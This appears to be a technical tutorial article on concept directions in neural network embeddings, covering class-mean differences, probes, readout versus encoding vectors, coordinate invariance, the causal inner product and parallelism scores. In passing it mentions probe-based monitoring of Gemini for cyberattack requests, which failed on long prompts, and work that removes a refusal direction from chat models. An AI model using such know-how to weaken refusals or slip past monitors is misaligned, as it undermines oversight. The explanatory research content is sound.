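# Class directions in neural network embeddings: when a difference vector tracks a concept

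## Embeddings, class means and the vector between them

A neural network converts an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and transforms that list step by step until it reaches an output. The list at any step is an embedding of the input. To find out how a network stores a concept, such as "dog" or "written in French", researchers often average the embeddings of inputs that have the concept and subtract the average embedding of inputs that lack it. Many papers treat the resulting vector as the direction of the concept inside the network.

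The assumption behind this practice, that networks represent features of their inputs as directions in embedding space, is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They found that much of this literature uses the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

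### Layers and the lists they produce

A layer is one step of the computation. It takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by weights fixed in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. A language model first cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of the word "cat", which might become token number 1777 and then a vector that begins with 0.41. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" becomes different in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

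Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers at each layer. A ten-token sentence therefore has 320 vectors that could serve as its embedding, and the analyst has to choose among them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses the vector at a single token, the letter that answers a multiple-choice question. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of altruism in another model, averages the vectors over every token of the response.

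Image networks require a similar choice. The last blocks of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, output a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) pooled over the grid to get one list of 2,048 numbers. In neuroscience, the list holds the activity of recorded neurons or of the small volumes of brain tissue that a scanner can distinguish.

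Some numbers in an embedding stand for one concept, but many have no clear meaning on their own, as Bau (2024) explains in the lecture notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. This is why researchers looking for concepts turned from single numbers to directions, which combine many of them.

### A class as a cloud of points

The numbers in an embedding can serve as coordinates. A photograph of a dog on a sofa is then a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a photograph of another breed on a lawn is another point some way off. All the dog photographs together form a cloud, which neuroscientists call an object manifold or concept manifold. For many purposes they need only a rough description of its shape. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) summarises it by a centre and a radius along each of a set of perpendicular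 directions.

A class mean is the sum of the class's embeddings divided by their number. Subtracting one class mean from another gives the *mean difference*. This vector doesn't take into account how spread out the embeddings in each class are, which affects how easily the classes can be separated. Two classes with means 2 units apart are easy to separate if each class is 0.1 units wide, but hard to separate if each is 5 units wide.

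Researchers describe the spread of embeddings within a class with the *within-class covariance*, a matrix with one row and one column per dimension. The diagonal entries are the variances of each dimension around the class mean, and the other entries show how each pair of dimensions varies together. If a class has just two embeddings, (0,0) and (2,2), the mean is (1,1), each dimension has variance 1, and the covariance between them is also 1 because they rise together. If the embeddings are (0,2) and (2,0) instead, the mean and variances stay the same but the covariance becomes −1. With more than one class, researchers usually compute a matrix for each class and average them, as *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) does at every layer of a network.

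In one well-known setting, the spread within each class nearly vanishes. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training images, the last-layer embeddings of each class contract onto their mean. The mean then describes the class's embeddings almost completely. The same may not hold for earlier layers, or for concepts that were never training labels.

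### Four means and their difference

Suppose a network represents each photograph of a cat or dog as an embedding of three numbers, and half the photographs of each animal were taken indoors and half outdoors. Here the background is the *context*, meaning whatever varies in the inputs besides the class. The average embeddings for the four conditions are as follows.

| | Indoors | Outdoors | Class mean |
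|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 1.5, 0) |
| Dog | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 1.5, 0) |
| Dog minus cat | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |

The mean difference is (2,0,0). Going outdoors moves an embedding by 3 units, more than changing from cat to dog does, but the background doesn't affect the result because it shifts both class means by the same amount and the subtraction cancels the shift. The shifts are equal because both classes have the same mix of indoor and outdoor examples. If most of the dogs had been outdoors and most of the cats indoors, the class difference would have included part of the background vector.

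In the example, the embedding of an outdoor dog is the sum of a dog vector and an outdoors vector, (2,0,0) + (0,3,0), with no extra term for the combination. The third number is zero throughout and represents all the dimensions that neither concept affects. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives this additive structure as one formal statement of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a network's hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes.

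The same table gives each embedding's *projection*, which is how far it lies along a direction. We compute it by scaling the direction to length 1, here (1,0,0), multiplying it with the embedding entry by entry and adding up the products. Both kinds of dog project to 2 and both kinds of cat to 0. A cutoff halfway between, at 1, sorts every photograph correctly, and is the same as assigning each one to the nearer class mean. This simple rule does well when examples are scarce. Li and colleagues estimated class means from a handful of images and found that no other common rule they tried, including support vector machines, did better. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) applies the rule to brain scans with five examples per concept.

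*Cosine* measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of length. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite). The cosine between the dog vector (2,0,0) and the outdoors vector (0,3,0) is 0, and the cosine between (2,0,0) and (2,3,0) is about 0.55.

If every cat photograph's embedding equaled its condition mean, half the cats would have 0 in the second dimension and half would have 3. The within-class covariance matrix for cats would then have a single nonzero entry, 2.25, which is the variance of that dimension. All the spread within the class would come from the background and be at right angles to the mean difference.

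A *linear classifier* multiplies each dimension of its input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Weights (1,0,0) with constant −1 give +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. Researchers call a linear classifier a probe when they fit it to a network's embeddings. Alain and Bengio, who introduced probes, compared them to thermometers because fitting one doesn't change the network. In ResNet-50, their probes misclassified 99% of images from the raw pixels and 31% at the last block, with an almost steady decline in between.

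A probe can classify well even if its weights don't point in the direction of the concept. In the example, the weights (1,0,7) classify as well as (1,0,0), because the third number in every embedding is zero. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues for this sort of reason that a mean difference and a set of probe weights are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

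The two are nonetheless exactly linked. If the means of two classes coincide, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any of the usual (convex) measures of error, and if the means differ, some linear predictor can. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this equivalence, which comes from earlier work on deleting concepts. Setting the first number to zero in all four conditions above makes both class means (0,1.5,0), so a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess.

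### Contrastive pairs

Real inputs differ in many more ways than one background, too many to balance by hand. A *contrastive pair* avoids much of this problem by using two inputs that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, such as a dog on a particular sofa and a cat on the same sofa. If the sofa adds (0.3, −0.4, 0.9) to both embeddings, they become (2.3, −0.4, 0.9) and (0.3, −0.4, 0.9), and the difference is again (2, 0, 0). Averaging such differences over many pairs gives exactly the same vector as subtracting one class mean from the other for those inputs, so pairing changes only which inputs are averaged.

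For language models, the pairs are usually prompts. In Braun's example, the prompt offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. One copy ends with the letter for taking the money now and the other with the letter for waiting, and the concept is a preference for immediate reward. Panickssery and colleagues average over hundreds of such pairs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an earlier method that used a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate", so any other difference between those two words stayed in the vector.

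Even closely matched pairs differ in more than the behaviour, because the answer letter also changes within each pair. Panickssery and colleagues found that embeddings always separate by whether the letter is A or B, but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the layers. Averaging across pairs cancels the letter's contribution if A is the behaviour-matching answer about half the time, but the difference within any single pair still includes it.

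### Three claims about a direction

Finding a difference vector proves very little, because any two sets of inputs have somewhat different averages, even two random samples of the same photographs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had the same problem with directions taken from linear classifiers. They typically refitted each one 500 times against fresh batches of random images and discarded concepts whose results were inconsistent. This guards against noise but does not settle what a stable direction means. People who call a vector "the dog direction" may mean any of three separate claims.

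One standard is that the direction is *invariant*, meaning it is the same in every context. The toy example meets this standard for its two backgrounds. A familiar illustration from word embeddings is that "actor" minus "actress" should point the same way as "man" minus "woman".

Another is that the direction is *specific*, meaning that it carries this concept and no other. Suppose every dog in the photographs wears a collar and no cat does. The mean difference could still be invariant, at (2,0,0) both indoors and outdoors, but we could not tell from the table whether it stood for dogs, collars or a mixture of the two.

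The last is that the model *uses* the direction. If the next layer of the toy network multiplied the first number by zero, the dog vector would be unchanged. It could be highly specific, and a probe would still find it without error, but it would have no effect on the network's output. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and they criticize much of the literature for conflating the two. Probes provide evidence about formation, but evidence of use requires an intervention, in which the experimenter alters the embedding and checks whether the output changes to match.

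None of the three claims implies another, and each holds only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. The definition can matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues recall a small network that learned the board game Othello from game records. Linear probes for "black stone" versus "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. An analyst who had probed only for colour might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

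These distinctions matter to interpretability researchers because they use class directions in several ways that depend on different claims. In probing, a developer reads a concept off the embeddings as the model runs. Google DeepMind uses probes to monitor Gemini for requests to help with cyberattacks, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes fitted to short prompts did poorly on long ones, which is a failure of invariance. In concept testing for vision models, Kim and colleagues move an image's embedding slightly towards "striped" and check whether the score for "zebra" rises. This test misleads if the striped direction also encodes something else. Steering, as described in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), adds a multiple of the mean difference to the embeddings while the model runs, to try to change its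 behaviour. It can work only if later layers respond to that change. Concept removal methods, such as the one in *LEACE* (2023), edit embeddings until the class means coincide. A hospital might, for instance, use such a method to share chest X-ray embeddings for diagnosing a collapsed lung without disclosing which patients had a chest tube.

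## Encoding directions, readout directions and the choice of coordinates

The term "concept direction" may refer to any of three vectors. The *encoding direction* is the direction in which an embedding moves when the concept changes and everything else stays fixed. The *readout direction* is the weight vector of a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the embedding. The third is the vector that an experimenter adds in a steering experiment to change the model's behaviour. In simple cases all three coincide, so they are easy to confuse. Some papers call encoding directions "patterns" or "signals" and readout directions "filters" or "decoding directions".

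Suppose an embedding has two numbers. Changing a photograph from cat to dog adds (1, 0), and each extra unit of brightness adds (1, 1). The encoding direction for "dog" is (1, 0), but it makes a poor readout because the first number also rises with brightness, so a bright cat can get the same score as a dim dog. The weights (1, −1) avoid this because each unit of brightness adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the score, while the change from cat to dog adds 1. The best readout direction is 45 degrees away from the encoding direction.

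If we add (1, 0) to the embedding of a cat, we get the embedding of a dog at the same brightness. If we add the readout weights (1, −1) instead, we move the embedding two units towards "dog" but also reduce brightness by one unit, because (1, −1) equals two dog vectors minus one brightness vector. An experimenter who checked only the classifier's score would see it rise by 2 and miss the change in brightness.

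If the cats and dogs in the sample are equally bright on average, the mean difference is (1, 0), which is the encoding direction. A classifier fitted to the same photographs tilts away from that direction because the brightness direction overlaps with it. The angle between encoding and readout directions can be much larger than 45 degrees. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a feature's encoding and readout vectors can be nearly perpendicular.

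### What happens when the coordinates change

The coordinates of an embedding are partly arbitrary. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. If we multiply the incoming weights and constant term of one of these neurons by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, its coordinate in the embedding becomes ten times as large, but the network's output stays the same for every input.

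A change of coordinates turns each embedding h into h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. If two embeddings differ by v, they differ by Av after the change, because the shift cancels. Mean differences transform the same way, as does any vector added to an embedding.

Readout weights transform differently, because they have to give the same score in the new coordinates as in the old ones. The new weights are w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Then w′ᵀh′ = wᵀA⁻¹(Ah + t) = wᵀh + w′ᵀt. The last term is the same for every input, so the classifier's constant can absorb it.

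The two rules can give very different results. For example, if A multiplies the second coordinate by ten, its inverse transpose divides that coordinate by ten.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Readout weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Change in score when the concept changes | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine between the two vectors | 1 | about 0.20 |

The score still changes by 2, since 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. The vectors now have lengths of about 10.05 and 1.005, so their cosine is 2/10.1 and the angle between them is nearly 80 degrees. The two networks can compute the same function, even though the original encodes and reads the concept along the same line and the stretched one does not.

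Steering with probe weights has the same problem, because it changes two functionally identical networks in different ways. It adds (1, 1) in the original network but (1, 0.1) in the stretched one, which is (1, 0.01) in the original coordinates and barely changes the second number.

Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning readout weights into displacements that gives consistent results under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that turns all weights into zero. A useful conversion needs an *inner product*, a rule for multiplying two vectors into a number that also defines lengths and angles. Every inner product has the form uᵀMv for some suitable matrix M. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix, and nothing in the data or the network's output gives a reason to prefer it.

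### What a claim about a direction has to specify

Yao and colleagues mainly argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in what counts as relabelling the same representation. They ask researchers to state the object (such as a displacement, a set of readout weights or a subspace), the procedure that produces it, the predicate asserted of it, and the group of transformations that count as relabelling. When the coordinates change, the procedure should return the same object in its new coordinates, and a predicate that was true should stay true.

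The procedure needs its own entry because two methods can each give a line through the space and still behave differently when the coordinates change. A mean difference follows the displacement rule under any invertible A, but a leading principal component (the direction in which embeddings vary most) does not always, because stretching a coordinate can give that coordinate the most variance. Probes have a similar weakness when fitted with the usual penalty on large weights, because the penalty depends on the units of each coordinate.

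Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the largest group of transformations that leaves them unchanged.

| Transformations that count as relabelling | What they permit | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Affine maps | Any invertible A and any shift | Parallel displacements, the number of dimensions a set of embeddings fills, whether two subspaces intersect |
| Similarities | Rotation, reflection, shift and one rescaling of all coordinates together | All of the above, plus cosines, right angles, principal components and nearest neighbours |
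| Isometries | Rotation, reflection and shift | All of the above, plus lengths, distances and the size of a steering step |

In the example of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, the dog-minus-cat vector was (2, 0, 0) in both settings. Any affine map keeps these two vectors equal to each other, but it may not preserve the right angle between the dog vector and the outdoors vector. If we replace the first number of every embedding with the sum of the first two, the dog vector is still (2, 0, 0), but the outdoors vector changes from (0, 3, 0) to (3, 3, 0). The cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71, although the outdoor dog is still the sum of a dog vector and an outdoors vector.

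So a class difference that is identical in every context stays identical under another choice of coordinates, but orthogonal concepts may not stay orthogonal. In most real results, the differences are not identical across contexts. If the difference vectors from two contexts have a cosine of 0.8, another choice of coordinates could raise or lower it.

An analysis with several steps is only as general as its most restrictive step. Yao and colleagues give the example of Arditi and others' work on refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi and others added a mean difference to the embeddings at its original length. Separately, they removed each embedding's component along the same line, which does not depend on the length of the mean difference. Both interventions changed the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues accept both results, but argue that neither intervention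 supports the stronger conclusion that a single direction governs refusal.

Differences in vector length also make steering papers hard to compare. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours but not across layers, and embeddings grow longer as they pass through the network. The earlier method with single prompt pairs did no rescaling, so a steering strength of 5 means different things in the two papers.

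### Why cosines fail for queries and keys

Researchers could avoid much of this by counting only isometries as relabelling. Yao and colleagues reply that the architecture sometimes rules this out. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each attention head computes a *query* vector and a *key* vector for every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information passes between them.

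Only the dot products between queries and keys affect the output. If we multiply every key's second number by ten and divide every query's second number by ten, every dot product stays the same. But the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71, become (1, 0) and (1, 10), which have a cosine of 0.10. The model's weights can absorb any invertible transformation of this kind, so the cosine between two keys can change without changing the function the model computes.

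Many recent models also use RoPE, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This removes some of the freedom to choose coordinates, but each pair can still have its own scale, which is enough to change the cosines. The argument does not apply to the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, where most published concept directions come from, because rescaling queries and keys has no effect there.

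KeyDiff does depend on the cosines between keys, which it uses to choose which stored keys to discard to save memory. Yao and colleagues point out that two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to discard different tokens, though they do not question its performance. They suggest replacing the cosine with the average squared change in attention scores when one key takes the place of another, which is the same for both sets of weights.

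Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in that network are facts about it. They add that researchers who make broader claims need to show that the angles are stable across training runs, and that they rarely do.

### The causal inner product

The final layer of a language model has the same kind of freedom as queries and keys. The model computes an embedding λ of the whole context and has an *unembedding* vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. The dot product of λ and γ is the word's *logit*, a score that the model converts into a probability. If we replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, all the probabilities stay the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) concludes that training cannot single out an inner product, and proposes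 choosing one based on the meanings of words.

They define a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the differences between the unembedding vectors in all such pairs point the same way, that shared direction is the concept's unembedding representation. It is a readout direction, because the log odds of "queen" over "king" equal the dot product of λ with γ(queen) − γ(king). The matching encoding direction, which they call the embedding representation, is the direction in which λ moves when "He is the monarch of England" becomes "She is the monarch of England", provided that the probabilities of unrelated concepts stay fixed.

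Two concepts are "unrelated" here if they are *causally separable*, meaning that each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot undergo both at once.

A *causal inner product* is any inner product under which the unembedding directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. If M is its matrix and γ_W is the readout direction for gender, then Mγ_W is the encoding direction for gender. This is because a step that changes gender alone must leave the score of every separable concept Z unchanged, so its dot product with each γ_Z must be zero. Mγ_W has this property by definition, and if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, no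 other line does. M therefore converts readout directions into encoding directions, which coordinates alone cannot do.

Finding M requires the further assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any concept separable from it. For example, learning that a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In d dimensions, this still leaves d positive numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues state that they have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Using this matrix is equivalent to *whitening* the vocabulary (transforming the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance) and then taking ordinary dot products.

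The causal inner product does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose two concept directions are perpendicular, (1, 1) and (1, −1), in a vocabulary whose vectors have variance 1 in each dimension. Stretching the second coordinate tenfold gives (1, 10) and (1, −10), whose ordinary cosine is −0.98. But the second coordinate now has variance 100, so the causal inner product divides its contribution by 100, giving 1 − 100/100 = 0, as before.

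Park and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, capitalization and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair aligned with the average direction of the concept's other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Most concept directions were nearly perpendicular to each other under the causal inner product, except within families such as the verb forms.

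They also used Cov(γ)⁻¹ to turn the male-to-female readout direction into a steering vector. Steering changed the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen", and at a strength of 0.3, "king" dropped out of the top five. In the same experiments, the preference for "King" over "king" stayed the same, as the theory predicts for a separable concept such as capitalization.

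### Objections to the definition

The definition requires concepts that a single token can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives truthfulness as a counterexample. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single word makes it false, and no pair of words stands for true and false statements in general. Many of the concepts that people want to steer or monitor also can't be expressed by a single token.

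Even when a pair exists, it may not identify one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank as playing cards. Averaging over many pairs helps, as it does with contrastive prompts, but the average still contains any other difference that all the pairs share, so the analyst's choice of pairs partly defines the concept.

Golechha, Bushnaq and others, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular. They repeated a follow-up study by Park's group, which used the same inner product on hierarchies such as "mammal" within "animal". Words for joy were roughly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. They got the same result with categories made of random words and with an unembedding matrix filled with random numbers. This is partly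 because random directions in n dimensions have cosines of around 1/√n, or 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B.

A near-zero value under this inner product is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately. Values that differ from zero are more informative, and some remain after whitening. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts the arrangement of whitened word vectors in Gemma 2B from how often words appear together, and the predictions fit substantially better than a shuffled baseline.

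The value of whitening for studying meaning seems to depend on the task. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) used a method that splits vectors into sums of a few interpretable parts, and found no coherent parts in the unembedding matrix without whitening. By contrast, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared words' positions along concept directions with human ratings of those words. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in the original coordinates and fell after whitening, which suggests that some of the overlap between concepts reflects how people use them. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested 17 models and found that the particular axes of the causal inner product gave no advantage in transferring concepts between languages.

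Park and Veitch have since criticised the approach themselves, in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026). They note that it controls differences between logits, but probabilities can still shift when those differences stay the same. Steering from "king" to "queen" could leave the ratio between the probabilities of "King" and "king" unchanged while an unrelated word such as "friend" gains probability from both. They also call the common practice of adding probe weights to an embedding a "type mismatch", because the two follow different transformation laws.

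Their alternative, dual steering, again converts a readout vector into a displacement by multiplying it by an inverse covariance, but it weights the vocabulary by the model's current probabilities and recomputes the covariance after each small step. In Gemma-3-4B and an image-text model, dual steering disturbed unrelated outputs less than direct addition did. The gap was smallest when the added vector was a mean difference between embeddings, which is already a displacement and needs no conversion.

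### Estimating both directions from embeddings

Both versions of this approach rely on the output vocabulary, so they apply directly only to the last layer. For concepts without word pairs, Nguyen and Leng return to contrastive prompts. They scale the embedding difference from each pair of prompts to a standard length before adding the differences up, so that a few very large ones can't dominate the sum. Length depends on the choice of coordinates, and they try both ordinary length and a length based on the covariance of the vocabulary.

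Vision networks usually have no vocabulary. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, instead learn both directions for each concept from the embeddings of image patches. They treat an embedding as a sum of encoding vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present, plus "distractors" such as brightness in the example above. A good readout vector for a concept is perpendicular to the distractors and to every other concept's encoding vector.

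Their method finds readout directions without labels, by sorting patches into clusters so that each patch belongs to only a few. To get the encoding direction, it measures how much each coordinate of the embedding changes, on average, per unit of the readout score. The estimate is Σw divided by the variance of the score, where Σ is the covariance of the embeddings and w is the readout direction. Under a change of coordinates A, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and w becomes A⁻ᵀw, so Σw becomes AΣw and transforms as a displacement should. The method uses the covariance of the embeddings where Park and colleagues used the covariance of the vocabulary.

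The estimate goes wrong when concepts exclude each other. A patch that shows a car rarely shows a tree, so across all patches, high car scores coincide with low tree scores, and the estimated car direction partly represents the absence of trees. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by estimating each concept's direction only from patches that contain the concept. They also add a training penalty when one concept's readout vector overlaps with another's encoding vector. In synthetic data with eight dimensions, three concepts and two distractors, the method recovered the true encoding directions almost perfectly. Without the penalty, the typical error in the readout scores rose from 0.06 to 0.31, and the encoding directions became less accurate.

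The true encoding directions of real networks are unknown, so the team checked its estimates indirectly. They started from images that contained a concept, adjusted the pixels to raise the concept's readout score, and recorded the path of the embeddings. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, two image classifiers, about 90% of the estimated encoding directions had a cosine above 0.7 with this path. A cosine that high is far above chance in spaces of hundreds of dimensions, but it allows angles of up to about 45 degrees. The check is also imperfect because optimising pixels for a readout score can change other things in the image, whereas an encoding direction is defined with everything else held fixed.

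## When the class difference is the same in every context

Researchers check whether a class difference is invariant by computing it separately in each context and comparing the results. They first looked for this invariance in word embeddings, an older type of embedding that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

### Word analogies

In 2013, Mikolov and others reported that arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. To complete the best-known example, "man is to woman as king is to ...", they took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and searched the vocabulary for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. The answer is "queen". The method should work if the step from male to female is the same for royalty as for everyone else, so people took high analogy scores as evidence for constant directions.

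Linzen questioned this evidence in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016). A candidate word can score well because the two differences match, or just because it lies close to the starting word. The usual procedure also excluded the three input words as answers. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) recounts that without this rule, the search usually returns one of the inputs, most often the starting word, here "king".

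*Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) summarises Linzen's figures. When he allowed the input words as answers, accuracy fell to zero in 9 of the 15 categories of a standard test set. For plural nouns, the nearest neighbour of the starting word was the right answer 70% of the time, and the full method improved on this by only 10%. The vectors for "apple" and "apples" are so similar that a search near "apple" will often return "apples" if "apple" is excluded, whatever the difference vector is. *Sentence Analogies* (2020), which applies the method to whole sentences, reports scores both with and without excluding the inputs.

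The stricter test has the opposite fault, because it can fail even when the differences agree fairly well. If all word vectors have length 1 and the two differences are equally long, the right answer outscores the starting word only when the cosine between the differences is above 0.5. Differences with a cosine of 0.4 would fail, although 0.4 is far above chance in a space of several hundred dimensions.

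### The parallelism score

It is simpler to measure the angle between class differences from different contexts. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measured this for recordings from monkey brains and called the cosine of the angle the *parallelism score*.

In the earlier example of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, dog minus cat was (2, 0, 0) in both settings. Suppose instead that the average outdoor dog is at (2, 3, 2) and the other three averages are unchanged.

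| | Indoors | Outdoors | Class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 1.5, 0) |
| Dog | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 2) | (2, 1.5, 1) |
| Dog minus cat | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |

The indoor and outdoor differences have a dot product of 4 and lengths of 2 and 2.83, so their cosine is 0.71 and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The mean difference for all the photographs together is (2, 0, 1), which is 27 degrees from the indoor difference and 18 degrees from the outdoor one. An analyst who computed only this pooled vector could not tell that the indoor and outdoor differences point in different directions.

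*Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) gives a general method for inputs with several yes-or-no properties. The analyst picks one property, computes its class difference at every setting of the others, and averages the cosines between all pairs of these differences. With three properties, this gives four difference vectors and therefore six cosines.

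Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show what pulls the score below 1. They separate a part of the class difference that both contexts share from an *interaction* part that changes sign between them. In the example the shared part is (2, 0, 1) and the interaction part is (0, 0, 1). Adding them gives the outdoor difference, and subtracting them gives the indoor one. If the two parts are perpendicular, the parallelism score is

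(1 − ν) / (1 + ν),

where ν is the squared length of the interaction part divided by the squared length of the shared part. The score is 1 when there is no interaction, 0 when the parts are equally long, and negative when the interaction is longer. The parts in the example are not quite perpendicular, so the formula gives 0.67 instead of the true 0.71.

Like most cosines, a score of 0.71 depends on how each dimension is scaled. Bernardi and colleagues rescaled the activity of each recorded neuron to the same variance but did not rescale the units of their artificial network, so their scores for brains and networks are not strictly comparable.

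### Training in one context and testing in another

*Cross-condition generalization* measures how much a change in the class direction between contexts reduces a classifier's accuracy. An experimenter trains a linear classifier in some contexts and tests it in others. Ordinary testing is much easier to pass because the test photographs, though new, come from the same mix of contexts as the training photographs.

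Suppose each of the four groups in the table is a small round cloud of points. A classifier trained indoors uses the direction (1, 0, 0) with a cutoff of 1 and sorts every outdoor photograph correctly. A classifier trained outdoors uses the direction (1, 0, 1). Outdoor cats score 0 and outdoor dogs score 4 on average, so the cutoff is 2. Indoor dogs' scores are centered on that cutoff, so the classifier labels half of them as cats. Accuracy is therefore 100% when training indoors and testing outdoors and 75% the other way around, though the cosine between the differences is the same in both cases. Researchers usually report the average over all such splits, which here would be 87.5%.

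Yang and colleagues derive an approximate link between the two measures. The error rate in the new context is

Φ(−Lα / 2σ),

where α is the parallelism score, L is the length of the class difference in the new context, σ is the spread of the embeddings along the classifier's direction, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under a bell curve. For the classifier trained indoors, with σ = 1, the formula gives an error of 16%. It would give 8% if the differences were parallel and 50% if they were perpendicular.

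The formula assumes that the tester moves the cutoff to the midpoint between the class means of the new context. Doing so would correct the errors on indoor dogs in the example, but it requires data from the new context, which may not be available for a classifier already in use.

Even perfect parallelism does not guarantee generalization. If going outdoors adds (3, 3, 0) to every embedding, dog minus cat is (2, 0, 0) in both settings and the parallelism score is 1. But outdoor cats project to 3, well above the indoor cutoff of 1, so the classifier labels every outdoor animal a dog and gets half of them right. Good transfer also needs the class and context directions to be close to perpendicular. According to Bernardi and colleagues, generalization can also fail if the classes lie much closer together in the test contexts, or if noise that is stronger in some directions than others tilts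 the classifier away from the line between the class means.

### Shattering dimensionality

When the class difference is the same in every context, a linear classifier cannot make some other splits of the same embeddings. Four groups of photographs can form two equal classes in three ways: cats against dogs, indoors against outdoors, and indoor dogs and outdoor cats against indoor cats and outdoor dogs. In the original example, the four averages form a rectangle, so no linear classifier can make the third split. Moving the average for outdoor dogs to (2, 3, 2) takes it out of the plane of the other three, which makes all three splits possible.

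*Shattering dimensionality* is the average accuracy of linear classifiers over all ways of splitting the conditions into two equal groups, where a condition is one combination of class and context. It is high when a network could use the same embeddings for many different tasks. The shift that lowered the parallelism score from 1 to 0.71 also raised the shattering dimensionality, so there can be a trade-off between the two. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a wide range of moderately distorted arrangements score well on both shattering dimensionality and cross-condition generalization.

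### Hidden rules in the monkey brain

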